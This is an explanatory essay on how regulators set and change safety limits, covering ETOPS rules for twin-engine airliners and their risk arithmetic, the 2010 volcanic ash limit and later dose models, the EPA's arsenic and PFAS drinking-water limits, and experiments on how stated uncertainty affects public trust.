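According to Avgeekery's *The Boeing 767 and the Birth of ETOPS*, when Boeing engineer Dick Taylor asked for longer flights over water, FAA administrator Lynn Helms replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed them. The article dates the exchange to 1980, but Helms didn't take office until April 1981, so the details may be unreliable. AirlineReporter also lists Helms among the opponents of longer flights, along with the international federation of airline pilots' associations.

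The federation debated the question at its 1984 conference. It wanted twins to stay within 60 minutes of an airfield in case an engine failed, and called for more safety studies. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *From Montreal to Tel Aviv in 11 Hours* reported that Boeing and some governments considered 90 minutes safe. International guidelines already allowed 90 minutes, and Australian Aviation's *ETOPS Comes of Age* notes that this was measured at the speed of an aircraft with all its engines running. The guidelines therefore allowed more than one and a half times the distance that the American rule did.

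The FAA set out to make ocean flights by twin-engine airliners at least as safe as flights by existing jets with three or four engines. Mayday (1985), in *Safety Topics*, reported that each airline would have to prove that its aircraft and crews met the criteria. The FAA pointed out that military and business jets with two engines had crossed the North Atlantic safely for years.

On 1 February 1985, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 767 flew from Boston to Paris on a route that took it up to 75 minutes from an airport. The new route was only 76 nautical miles shorter than the old one. Eleven FAA representatives on board watched the engine readings. In June the agency published criteria for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport.

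### How an aircraft and an airline qualify

| Longest diversion | Year introduced in the US | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 (set in 1988) |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 2000 | 0.02 |
| Other approvals beyond 180 minutes | 2007 | 0.01 |

A rate of 0.05 means one in-flight shutdown per 20,000 engine hours, and 0.01 means one per 100,000. ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, reproduces the current 0.01 limit in a training sheet.

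The FAA approves the aircraft type and the airline separately. Its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the rule that made the programme formal regulation, describes both procedures. To approve an aircraft type, the agency first checks the systems that a long diversion would depend on. For example, the aircraft needs at least three independent electrical generators, and its cargo fire suppression must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

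The FAA then examines the service record. Its *Appendix K* normally requires the world fleet with that combination of aircraft and engine to have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours. Officials calculate the shutdown rate over the past 12 months, study the cause of each shutdown and list the corrections that every approved aircraft must have. If the rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer must show that these corrections will lower it to 0.02. After a year of flights at 120 minutes, the type can qualify for 180 minutes.

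An engine type with a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would average five in 250,000 hours. But a type with a true rate of 0.03 would still have about one chance in four of recording five or fewer. The count alone therefore cannot separate acceptable engines from slightly worse ones, which is a good reason to study the causes of shutdowns as well.

Under the original programme, an airline normally needed 12 months' experience with the aircraft and engine before flying routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that level before moving to 180 minutes. The FAA could shorten these periods. The airline also had to set up a stricter maintenance programme, train its crews, complete a test flight and plan every route around airports with acceptable weather and rescue services.

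At first, the FAA had no numerical reliability standard. Between 1985 and 1988 it told manufacturers to correct every engine problem that appeared in service, and it kept adding to the list of required changes. Airlines objected that they had no say in these upgrades. The 1988 criteria set a target rate, which the agency could use to decide when an approved aircraft was reliable enough. In 1990 its managers agreed not to demand further changes unless the aircraft missed the target or had another unsafe condition.

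In 1994 the agency also created a way to qualify without a service record. FAA (2003) describes special conditions under which the Boeing 777 could receive 180-minute approval as soon as it entered service. Boeing had to show that the 777 did not repeat design faults from earlier aircraft, put it through more demanding tests, and track problems as they appeared. The agency thus loosened its evidence requirement by accepting tests before service in place of years of passenger flights.

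### The chance of losing both engines

At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, an engine has a 0.00002 chance of failing in any one hour. Suppose an aircraft makes an eight-hour flight and would need three hours to reach an airport on one engine. If the engines fail independently:

Chance that either engine fails = 2 × 8 × 0.00002 = 0.00032

Chance that the other fails during the diversion = 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006

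Chance that both fail = 0.00032 × 0.00006 ≈ 0.00000002

The chance of a double engine failure on such a flight is therefore about 2 in 100 million. If airlines made a thousand of these flights a day, there would be about one double failure every 140 years. The calculation overstates the risk for a real route because it assumes that the first engine always fails at the farthest point from an airport. For a piston twin of 1952, flying for eight hours with an airport always one hour away, the chance would have been about 1 in a million. By this measure, the jet was about 50 times safer, even though its diversion was three times as long.

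Halving the shutdown rate to 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours halves both the chance that one engine shuts down and the chance that the other fails during the diversion, so the risk of losing both falls to a quarter, or about 1 in 200 million. Defense Daily estimated that at this rate a single engine would shut down on about one in 6,200 eight-hour flights.

The FAA used this squared relationship to justify flights beyond 180 minutes. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule, measured exposure to risk with an index:

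Index = *L* × *D* × *E*²

The index is *L* × *D* × *E*², where *L* is the route length in nautical miles, *D* is the average distance to a diversion airport in nautical miles and *E* is the shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours. A typical 180-minute operation had an index of 5,500 × 800 × 0.02² = 1,760. If the shutdown rate halved to 0.01, the average diversion distance could rise to 3,200 nautical miles without changing the index.

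The agency therefore proposed to let twins with better engines fly farther from an airport at the same calculated risk, instead of keeping the old distances and letting the risk fall. Its own advisers still thought it prudent for twins to stay within 180 minutes of an airport whenever possible, because risk rises with the length of the diversion.

Airbus was among those that opposed extending the limit further. AVweb's *ETOPS Mania* describes concerns about a crew flying for hours on one engine, with a heavier workload, growing fatigue and less redundancy. It also says commercial interests strongly influenced the debate. Airbus later sold long-range twins of its own, and AirportFYI's *First ETOPS Certification for Twins Over Oceans* gives the limit for its A350 as 370 minutes.

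### Failures with a shared cause

The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the two engine failures, which is valid only if the first failure doesn't change the probability of the second. But both engines can stop because a mechanic made the same mistake on each or because the fuel was contaminated.

Suppose that one shutdown in a thousand has a cause that also stops the other engine. On the eight-hour flight, the chance of losing both engines this way is 0.00032 × 0.001, or about 3 in 10 million, which is 17 times the chance of two independent failures. Halving the shutdown rate would cut the risk of two independent failures by three quarters, but the risk from a shared cause only by half.

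Extra engines offer little protection against a problem that affects all of them. An Eastern Air Lines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines after mechanics incorrectly fitted the devices that detect metal particles in the oil. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. Regulators later revised the limits for ash in an emergency. The FAA considered the biggest threats to long flights to be failures with a shared cause, failures that set off others, and running out of fuel, regardless of the number of engines.

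The extended-operations rules address several of these threats directly:

| Threat | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The same maintenance error on both engines | The airline must avoid having one person work on both engines at once, and must verify repairs |
| A worn engine that fails under extra load after the other stops | The airline must monitor engine condition and oil consumption |
| Too little fuel for a diversion | The airline must plan fuel for a worst-case diversion |
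| An unnoticed fuel leak or loading error | New designs must alert the crew while they can still reach an airport |
| Heavy rain or hail | Manufacturers must design engines to withstand them |

Two flights had already shown the need for better fuel precautions. An Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel in 1983 because ground staff had loaded too little, and an Air Transat A330 ran out in 2001 because its crew did not know about a leak. Both landed without engine power. But the 2007 rule let many aircraft keep flying without the fuel alert, because it exempted existing twin-engine types that stayed within 180 minutes of an airport. The FAA also listed contaminated fuel as a shared cause, but none of its five example preventive measures dealt with contamination directly.

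### Why aircraft with more engines faced new rules

The 2007 rule loosened the limits for twins but began applying extended-operations requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines as well, when they flew more than 180 minutes from an airport.

The FAA's reasons had little to do with engine failure. Its advisers calculated that a three-engine aircraft with 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, or a four-engine aircraft with 0.1, would be as safe from a critical loss of thrust as a twin with 0.01. Modern engines shut down much less often than either rate, so the agency set no approval rate for three- and four-engine aircraft and did not require the special maintenance programme for them.

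A fire, a sick passenger or a loss of cabin pressure can force any aircraft to land, however many engines it has. In Boeing's sample of 73 pressure losses at cruising altitude between 1980 and 2000, 33 happened on aircraft with more than two engines. After such a loss, the crew descends to about 10,000 feet, where the aircraft burns more fuel. Boeing calculated that for about five hours in the middle of a 16-hour flight, a modern four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves would be unable to reach either end of its route at that altitude. Boeing had a commercial interest in this result because its twins competed with four-engine Airbus aircraft. Still, the regulations did have a gap, because they required aircraft to carry enough oxygen for a loss of pressure but did not require enough fuel.

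Airlines were also flying more often over the Arctic and other remote regions, while the US military had abandoned diversion airports such as Adak and Wake Island. Under the new rule, aircraft with three or four engines had to carry enough fuel to reach an airport whenever they flew more than 90 minutes from one. Beyond 180 minutes, passenger flights also needed suitable diversion airports, satellite voice communication and fire suppression that would last through a diversion.

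Operators replied that 35 years of safe flying had shown such rules were unnecessary. The FAA exempted cargo aircraft with more than two engines from most of the rule because it could not justify the cost. It estimated the rule would cost airlines and US manufacturers of the larger passenger aircraft $7.7 million over 16 years.

An advisory group with more than 50 members drafted the rule over two years, and the FAA proposed it largely unchanged. Airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and organisations for families of accident victims took part. The group had plenty of expertise and a range of interests, but it did not separate assessing the evidence from choosing the policy. McCray and colleagues found that the strongest examples of planned adaptation kept these two tasks separate.

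### Reporting and withdrawal

Airlines must tell the FAA within 96 hours about engine shutdowns and diversions caused by faults. They must also investigate the causes. Manufacturers track the shutdown rate across the world fleet. If a type's rate exceeds its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will reduce it. The FAA can then order corrections or withdraw the type's approval.

The FAA does not automatically revoke an airline's approval when its engine shutdown rate is high. The agency compared two airlines flying twins for an average of ten hours a day. An airline with 100 aircraft accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten aircraft accumulates 73,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown raises its rate to 0.014 and keeps it above the limit for a year. The agency therefore looks for a common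 cause or a fault in the airline's procedures before it shortens the permitted diversion time or revokes the approval.

The 2018 restriction on the 787 came after Rolls-Royce diagnosed why several of its Trent 1000 engines had failed over the previous year. It found that, at high thrust and under certain conditions, air flowing through the engine made some compressor blades vibrate at their natural frequency, gradually weakening them until they could break.

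After one engine stops, the crew normally runs the other at high thrust for the rest of the diversion, and these blades were most likely to fail at high thrust. The remaining engine might also have had cracked blades already. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explained that the diversion would significantly increase the chance of a second failure. The calculation above would have missed this danger because it assumes that an engine fails at the same rate during a diversion as on an ordinary flight. The shutdown rate is a proxy threshold, and in this case it measured the risk of a second failure poorly.

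The FAA issued the directive on 17 April 2018 without first inviting comments, and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reported the cut from 330 to 140 minutes' flying time from an airport. The FAA banned extended operations for aircraft using certain thrust ratings, and set weight and air temperature limits for the others. Nine days later, it issued revised limits after Boeing updated its figures.

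About 262 aircraft were affected worldwide, only 14 of them registered in the United States, according to FAA's *CAN 2018 05* (2018). European regulators exempted engines with new or refurbished blades from the restriction for 300 flights. In January 2019, FAA (2019) extended the American restrictions to 787-8s with other versions of the Trent 1000.

### The safety record

Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 extended flights a month worldwide in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day by 2004. Over the same period, the engine shutdown rate fell by more than half. The FAA had once considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, but engines reached 0.01 or better. The agency attributes much of the improvement to the programme's design and maintenance requirements. Engines would probably have improved somewhat without them, so the overall trend cannot show how much the programme contributed.

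In March 2003 the crew of a United Airlines 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles shut down an engine over the Pacific after its oil overheated. The plane flew for 177 minutes on the other engine, against headwinds, and landed safely in Hawaii.

DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no extended-operations flight had been lost to a danger the programme was meant to address. He relied partly on Boeing for this and acknowledged that some might dispute it. Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 on an extended flight, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. DeSantis excluded it because investigators blamed faulty airspeed sensors and pilot error. He also excluded the 2008 crash of a British Airways 777 just short of the runway at Heathrow, after ice blocked part of its fuel system, because it happened during landing. Nobody died, but a shared cause such as ice in the fuel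 could also stop both engines far from land.

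## How much volcanic ash an aircraft may fly through

Volcanic ash can stop every engine on an aircraft at once. Until April 2010, the international rule was to avoid ash at any concentration. That month an eruption in Iceland spread ash over most of Europe, and within six days British regulators adopted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air (mg/m³). They had evidence from only a handful of past encounters and a few days of test flights, whereas regulators had used engine service records to loosen the limits for twin-engine airliners in stages over decades.

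### What ash does to a jet engine

Volcanic ash is a powder of sharp glass and rock. It melts at about 1,100 °C, well below the 1,400 °C or so inside a jet engine at cruising thrust, according to *Managing Volcanic Ash Risk to the Safety of Flights*. The particles wear away the compressor blades, melt in the combustion chamber and stick to the nozzle guide vanes, the fixed blades that direct hot gas onto the turbine. As the deposit narrows the gaps between the vanes, the compressor has to push against a growing blockage until the airflow breaks down. This breakdown, called a surge, can shut the engine down. *Maximising Airspace Use During Volcanic Eruptions*, by the Rolls-Royce engineers Clarkson and Simpson, identifies surge as the first critical failure that ash causes in most engines.

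Volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 near the Galunggung volcano in Indonesia in 1982, and of a KLM 747 near Mount Redoubt in Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted the engines at a much lower altitude. The usual explanation is that the ash deposited inside the engines cooled and broke off. Clarkson and Simpson doubt this, because photographs of other engines that stopped in ash and never restarted show that very little of the deposit had fallen off. They think the denser air lower down pushed enough gas through the gaps narrowed by the deposit to keep the flame alight.

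### Why the limit was zero

The volcanologist Ulrich Kueppers recalls in EARTH Magazine's *Of airplanes and ash clouds* that before 2010, airlines left the question of ash testing to engine manufacturers, who said no regulation required it. Flight Safety Foundation's *Forgotten Lesson* (2010) reports that scientists in the ash warning network had pressed for years for a safe ash concentration to be defined. Without one, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, told pilots to "avoid, avoid, avoid" ash at any concentration.

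Avoiding volcanic ash caused little disruption as long as the clouds drifted over quiet airspace. Nine advisory centres tracked the clouds, and airlines flew round them. According to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*, ICAO had formally concluded that airlines could always do so, and the British government dropped a disruptive Icelandic eruption from its list of major risks in 2009.

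A zero limit also depends on how much ash anyone can detect. According to ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026), a pilot may notice 0.01 mg/m³ in good light or miss 10 mg/m³ in bad light, and satellites detect ash from about 0.1 or 0.2 mg/m³. Computer models can predict ash too thin for pilots or satellites to detect. In April 2010 the London advisory centre, run by the Met Office, drew the contour that ICAO required around air with a predicted concentration of 0.2 mg/m³ or more. Authorities closed all the airspace inside it, so the working limit was 0.2 mg/m³ rather than zero. Ash covered most of Europe, so aircraft had no clear air to divert through.

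According to FlightGlobal, Padhraic Kelleher, head of airworthiness at the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), later told a conference in Iceland that nobody at the agency knew whether aircraft could tolerate more ash.

### From 14 to 20 April 2010

The eruption of Eyjafjallajökull intensified on Wednesday 14 April, and ash reached Scotland early the next morning. NATS, which runs British air traffic control, stopped handling commercial flights in the affected airspace at noon, and other countries did the same. That day five Finnish F-18 fighters returned to base, some with what looked like severe ash damage to their engines.

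CAA's *A history of ash and aviation* describes what happened next. On Friday the agency set up conference calls among almost 100 organisations to assess whether aircraft could fly safely in slightly denser ash. On Sunday the engine manufacturers said they needed more data on likely contamination before they would accept a new limit. On Monday Europe's transport ministers agreed to divide the sky into three bands by ash concentration, but the manufacturers still disagreed about what engines could tolerate.

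The manufacturers agreed on a joint position on Tuesday 20 April. The CAA's board met at 17:30 and adopted a limit of 2 mg/m³, and British airspace reopened at 22:00. Nine engine manufacturers publicly supported the limit. IFALPA's *Operations in the presence of volcanic contamination*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation, credits the ministers with the limit, but according to the CAA, the ministers had agreed only on the bands.

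Met Office (2010) reported that the eruption had continued through Tuesday and that winds were still carrying ash towards Britain. Its forecasters were now using the new limit to advise NATS.

The new limit still closed airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland for part of 3–5 May. On 11 May the CAA loosened the rule without changing the concentration limit, by removing a 60-mile buffer around the densest ash, according to AIN (2010). Also in May, the British and Irish authorities doubled the maximum ash concentration in which airlines could fly. FlightGlobal reported that each airline first had to assess, with its aircraft and engine manufacturers, whether its fleet could operate safely at the new level.

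| Predicted ash (mg/m³) | Until 20 April 2010 | From 20 April | After the May revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 2 | No flights | Flights with extra inspections | Flights with extra inspections |
| 2 to 4 | No flights | No flights | Flights for a limited time, after the airline's own risk assessment |
| Above 4 | No flights | No flights | No flights |

### The evidence for 2 milligrams

Over the first weekend, airliners without passengers flew behind an aircraft carrying instruments, and engineers examined the airliners' engines before and after, according to the CAA. Test flights by KLM, Lufthansa, Air France, British Airways and Airbus all ended without trouble. But a Met Office research aircraft found enough ash in some places to endanger a flight, FlightGlobal reported.

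A clean engine is weak evidence unless somebody knows how much ash it took in, as Manfred Birnfeld, a flight test engineer at Airbus, pointed out at the conference in Iceland. Michael Fabian, a professor of mechanical engineering, warned that damage might build up over several flights and be hard to find.

To judge how much ash engines could tolerate, officials used the "Safe-to-Fly" chart, which Rolls-Royce had made during the crisis. It plotted past encounters by ash concentration and put the two 747s at about 2,000 mg/m³, a thousand times the new limit. In *A re-evaluation of the 2010 quantitative understanding of the effects volcanic ash*, Clarkson, Majewicz and Mack (2016) reworked the engineering calculations for both flights and compared them with evidence on how dense and how visible such clouds are. They concluded that about 200 mg/m³ was more plausible, which made the limit a hundredth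 of the concentration in the two worst known cases rather than a thousandth. The chart had overstated the engines' tolerance, but the limit did not change because the corrected margin was still wide enough.

The limit also applied to forecast ash concentrations, since crews had no measurement of the ash around them. If a model predicted 2 mg/m³ and the true value was 10, an aircraft would take in five times as much ash as planned. Most of the errors may have been overestimates, however. Patrick Emmott of Rolls-Royce told the conference that inspections of engines predicted to have met ash usually showed that they had met none. That would make the limit stricter in practice than its stated value, at least on the routes those aircraft flew.

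In *The Impact Volcanic Ash has on Jet Engines*, a presentation to forecasters, Clarkson (2013) labelled 2 mg/m³ as the predicted ash concentration "used to get flights going in 2010". He said the time an engine would keep running in ash was uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

### Whether the airlines' losses set the number

The closure forced airlines to cancel about 100,000 flights, and the European Commission later put the direct cost at €1.7 billion. *Alice's Adventures in Volcano Land* (2017), by a writer stranded in Frankfurt, describes the shutdown as an "unequal political contest" with airline money on one side. The pilots' federation also says ministers acted under economic pressure.

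The timing supports the charge. Engines had not become more resistant to ash between Thursday and the following Tuesday, and the manufacturers still disagreed on Monday. If the ash had drifted over empty ocean, nobody would have brought together 100 organisations to find a higher limit.

The usual reply is that the old rule wasn't based on measurements of engine tolerance either. During the closure, CAA (2010) said it was following manufacturers' guidance that engines should not encounter any ash. Günther Matschnigg of the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, called the closure "risk aversion, not risk management" and pointed to airlines that had operated near active volcanoes for years. British Airways, for example, kept at least 185 km from any visible plume and reported no harm, though it could not say how often it had done this or how much thin ash its aircraft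 had flown through.

This reply shows that the old limit lacked a basis, but it doesn't show that the new limit had a good one. The manufacturers' conduct is better evidence for the new limit. They would be blamed for an engine failure, and they held out for several days at the height of the losses, even though the airlines pressing for a decision were their customers. The CAA then enforced the new limit in May, even though this closed airports again. The losses probably affected when a decision had to be made, and therefore how little evidence it had to be based on, more than they affected the number chosen.

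Clarkson estimated in 2013 that substantially reducing the uncertainty about engines would cost more than £15 million. If the research had cost slightly more than that, it would still have been only about 1% of what the airlines lost in April 2010.

### From concentration to dose

A concentration limit treats five minutes in an ash cloud the same as five hours. Clarkson and Simpson therefore multiplied concentration by time to get a dose, measured in gram-seconds per cubic metre (g·s/m³). This dose is proportional to the mass of ash entering the engine's core. Airlines and researchers had recorded about 239 encounters between 1975 and 2014, but very few records included enough information to estimate both concentration and duration.

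The two engineers ended up with 24 events, 15 involving ash and nine involving sand or dust. Some were ground tests, including a 2015 trial by a NASA and US Air Force programme that fed ash into an engine at about 1 and 10 mg/m³. At the same concentration, longer exposure generally did more damage. They set a threshold of 6 g·s/m³, slightly below the lowest dose that had plausibly endangered a flight. An engine in air with 2 mg/m³ of ash reaches that threshold after 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes, so this later work supports the 2010 limit for short exposures but not for long ones.

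A single dose for all concentrations is probably too strict for thin ash, because some of the deposit comes off again while the engine runs. Clarkson and Simpson described this with a simple model:

d*m*/d*t* = *ζcQ* − *λm*

Here *m* is the mass of ash stuck to the vanes, *c* is the concentration, *Q* is the volume of air entering the core each second, *ζ* is the fraction of ash that sticks, and *λ* is the rate at which the deposit sheds. The deposit stops growing when ash sticks as fast as it sheds, at *m* = *ζcQ*/*λ*. In dense ash the engine surges long before that. In thin ash the deposit may level off well short of causing a surge, though the ash continues to erode the compressor.

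For a hypothetical modern engine, the model gave a safe dose of about 15 g·s/m³ at 5 mg/m³. The engineers proposed using that dose for concentrations between 0.2 and 5 mg/m³. Aircraft would avoid denser ash, and exposure below 0.2 mg/m³ would be ignored.

| Concentration (mg/m³) | Time to reach 6 g·s/m³ | Time to reach 15 g·s/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 h 20 min | 20 h 50 min |
| 1 | 1 h 40 min | 4 h 10 min |
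| 2 | 50 min | 2 h 5 min |
| 4 | 25 min | About 1 h |
| 5 | 20 min | 50 min |

An aircraft's total ash exposure carries over from one flight to the next, much as a radiation worker's dose adds up over time. The airline can reset the total only after suitable inspections.

The evidence for the higher dose is limited. The 24 events were too few for a statistical estimate precise enough for aviation decisions. Rolls-Royce also kept the model's parameters confidential, so outsiders cannot check the increase from 6 to 15.

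### Airlines' own risk assessments and the 2025 forecasts

Under a dose limit, someone must track each engine's exposure, and the airline can do that better than air traffic control. After 2010 an ICAO task force produced guidance that makes operators responsible for flights in ash, overseen by their national regulators. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, British airlines could fly even in the densest band if they had a safety case, a documented argument that the operation would be safe. The disruption lasted only a few days.

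British rules still use ash concentration. The CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace* sets bands at 0.2, 2 and 4 mg/m³ and requires an approved safety case for flights in the middle band, between 2 and 4 mg/m³. It addresses exposure time only by advising that short flights in the lowest band should not significantly reduce engine safety margins. So far, the dose limit has supplemented the concentration limit rather than replacing it, mainly through manufacturers' data and airlines' own plans.

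To calculate a dose in advance, an airline needs to know how much ash is along a route. The older advisories mark the edge of detectable ash with a few points at six-hour intervals, and the area they outline often includes clean air. On 27 November 2025 the London and Toulouse centres began issuing forecasts of ash concentration on a fine grid, in layers 5,000 feet deep and at three-hour intervals. The forecasts also give the probability that the concentration at each point will exceed 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 mg/m³. ICAO's meteorologists chose these thresholds with the aerospace manufacturers' association, so the international forecasts use a threshold of 5 mg/m³ where the British bands use 4.

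The other seven centres are due to follow from 26 November 2026, although ICAO's *Combined APAC VAAC Management Report* (2026) says Tokyo will start only after a system upgrade due in early 2028. ICAO expects to make the service a formal standard from late 2030.

FlightGlobal (2025) reported that the Met Office estimates a repeat of the 2010 eruption would now cause half as much disruption. This is the forecasters' own estimate, and it depends on airlines and regulators using the new data. Four days before the new data launched, Hayli Gubbi in Ethiopia erupted for the first time in more than 8,000 years, giving the Met Office and the Toulouse centre a live trial. The Toulouse centre called the results very encouraging but warned that good forecasts are difficult when no observatory can describe the eruption, and many of the world's active volcanoes have no observatory.

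## What happens to public trust when a limit changes

Airlines and engine makers could compare the new ash limit with their own data, but most people who depend on a safety limit can't check it. They have to decide whether to trust the number and the officials who set it. In January 2001 the EPA cut its limit for arsenic in drinking water by 80 percent. It put the change on hold in March under a new president, then let it stand in October. Psychologists have since run experiments on how people react to uncertain and changing official figures. In most of them, officials who gave a numerical range lost little or no trust. In one, after new evidence contradicted the announcement, an official who had sounded sure lost more trust than one who had not.

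### The arsenic limit

The old US limit for arsenic in drinking water was 50 micrograms per litre (µg/L). The Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* dates it to 1975, before scientists classified arsenic as a carcinogen. In 1996 Congress told the EPA to update the limit. The agency asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US academies of science and engineering, to check its risk assessment, and the council's 1999 report found high cancer risks at 50 µg/L. The EPA then proposed 5 µg/L and invited comments on 3, 10 and 20, according to the council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001).

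The final arsenic rule appeared on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush took office. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001) set an unenforceable goal of zero and an enforceable limit of 10 µg/L. Water systems could technically have reached 3 µg/L, but the agency decided that the benefits at that level would not justify the costs. WaterWorld's *Arsenic Rule to Cost Water Systems Millions* notes that the EPA had used its power to weigh cost against health in only one earlier drinking water rule. Many utilities and towns still thought the agency had greatly underestimated their costs.

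On 20 March, three days before the rule was due to take effect, the EPA announced that it would reassess the science and the costs. EPA's *Drinking Water Arsenic Rule History* says the agency was responding to a "national debate" about both. The agency delayed the effective date twice, finally to February 2002, and the postponement drew a good deal of criticism. But the EPA never withdrew the rule, and the deadline for water systems to comply remained January 2006.

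The agency then convened three independent panels, on the health science, the cost of compliance and the benefits. The National Research Council handled the science and estimated the added lifetime risk of bladder or lung cancer at four concentrations, as EHS Today's *Study Shows Bigger Risk From Arsenic in Drinking Water* reported:

| Arsenic in daily drinking water (µg/L) | Added lifetime risk |
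|---|---|
| 3 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | About 1.5 in 1,000 |
| 10 | More than 3 in 1,000 |
| 20 | Nearly 7 in 1,000 |

These estimates were higher than those behind the January rule, and they rise almost in proportion to the concentration. If the same proportion held at the old limit of 50, the risk would be at least 15 in 1,000. The EPA's estimate had relied mainly on a cancer study of people in Taiwan whose water contained far more arsenic than American tap water usually does, so it depended on the statistical model used to extend the results to low doses. Radiation regulators face the same problem when they use data from atomic bomb survivors to estimate small risks.

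On 31 October 2001 the EPA announced that the limit would stay at 10. Its administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, said the figure "protects public health based on the best available science" at an achievable cost. The agency declared that it would "not further postpone" the January rule, so it did not need to issue a new one.

### What the independent review contributed

The review did not change the limit, but it made some alternatives much harder to defend. The estimated risk at 20 µg/L, one of the options in the original proposal, was more than twice the risk at 10 µg/L. Going back to 50 µg/L would have meant rejecting two reports from the country's main scientific advisers. Whitman could also cite evidence that her own administration had asked for, not just her predecessor's.

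The panel's health findings alone supported a limit below 10. Robert Goyer, who chaired the panel, said in WaterWorld's *New evidence on arsenic confirms drinking water risks* that his committee had estimated the risks and that it was up to the government to decide on an acceptable level. The EPA had already chosen a limit in January by weighing the costs, and it kept that limit even though the estimated risk had gone up. Different people assessed the evidence and chose the policy, as in the five programmes that McCray and colleagues singled out.

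The public argument might have forced the EPA to keep the limit even without the three panels. Two of them had reported by the end of August 2001, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists, so we can't separate their influence from that of the public argument. We also can't tell from this episode whether people's trust in their tap water or in the agency rose or fell afterwards.

### The partial retreat on PFAS

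PFAS are industrial chemicals used in non-stick and stain-resistant products, and they persist in the environment for decades. In April 2024 the EPA set drinking-water limits of 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, the two most studied, and 10 parts per trillion each for three others. It also limited mixtures of those three and a fourth, PFBS. To apply the mixture rule, a water system divides each chemical's concentration by a health-based level for that chemical and adds the results. The total must not exceed 1. Two chemicals at 60% of their levels would total 1.2 and break the rule together, though neither would alone.

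In May 2025, under a new administration, the EPA said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but reconsider the rest. In September 2025 it asked a federal appeals court to strike those down, but the court refused to do so without a full hearing. On 18 May 2026 the EPA proposed to remove them itself, and to let water systems apply for two more years, until 2031, to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits. The court heard the wider case on 18 September, according to *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a tracker from Harvard Law School's Environmental and Energy Law Program. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, reported that neither proposal was final as of 21 November.

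With arsenic, the EPA said it doubted the science and the costs, so a scientific review could resolve at least the doubts about the science. With PFAS, the agency says its "sole" purpose is to correct an unlawful procedure, because the previous administration wrote the limits before completing a legally required step, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Changes to PFAS Drinking Water Rules* (2026). New evidence of harm would not address that argument. The current administrator, Lee Zeldin, even said that the chemicals might deserve stricter limits than before, as HealthDay's *Rollback of PFAS Drinking Water Standards Raises Safety Fears* (2026) reported. Ken Cook of the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, called the proposal a surrender to chemical lobbyists and utilities. He also argued that it may violate the drinking water law, which requires any revised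 standard to protect health at least as well as the one it replaces.

News reports can further confuse the public about such a change. On the day of the announcement, CNN's *Key landmark regulations against ‘forever’ toxins removed by Trump administration* (LaMotte, 2026) described the limits as already removed, but they were still law six months later.

### Stating the uncertainty in a number

Officials often worry that they will look incompetent if they admit how uncertain a figure is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there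 was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it. Other participants read about tigers in India or global warming, and reacted in much the same way.

The researchers measured the differences with Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. At a *d* of 0.55, a random person from the more trusting group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 65% of the time. At 0.15 the figure is 54%, barely better than a coin toss. Pooled across the four experiments, the effects were:

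| Change in trust compared with giving no uncertainty (*d*) | Numerical range | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range did almost no harm to people's trust in the source, while a vague verbal warning did some harm to their trust in both the figures and the source. The reaction was the same in the fourth experiment, which covered a divisive subject, migration to Britain. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but the range affected them no differently from anyone else.

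The team also ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019, showing each reader one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. Of these readers, 1,531 answered questions about it. Those who saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around the 3.9% rate thought the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The respondents chose to take part and already thought well of the statisticians, so the result may not hold for an audience that starts out suspicious.

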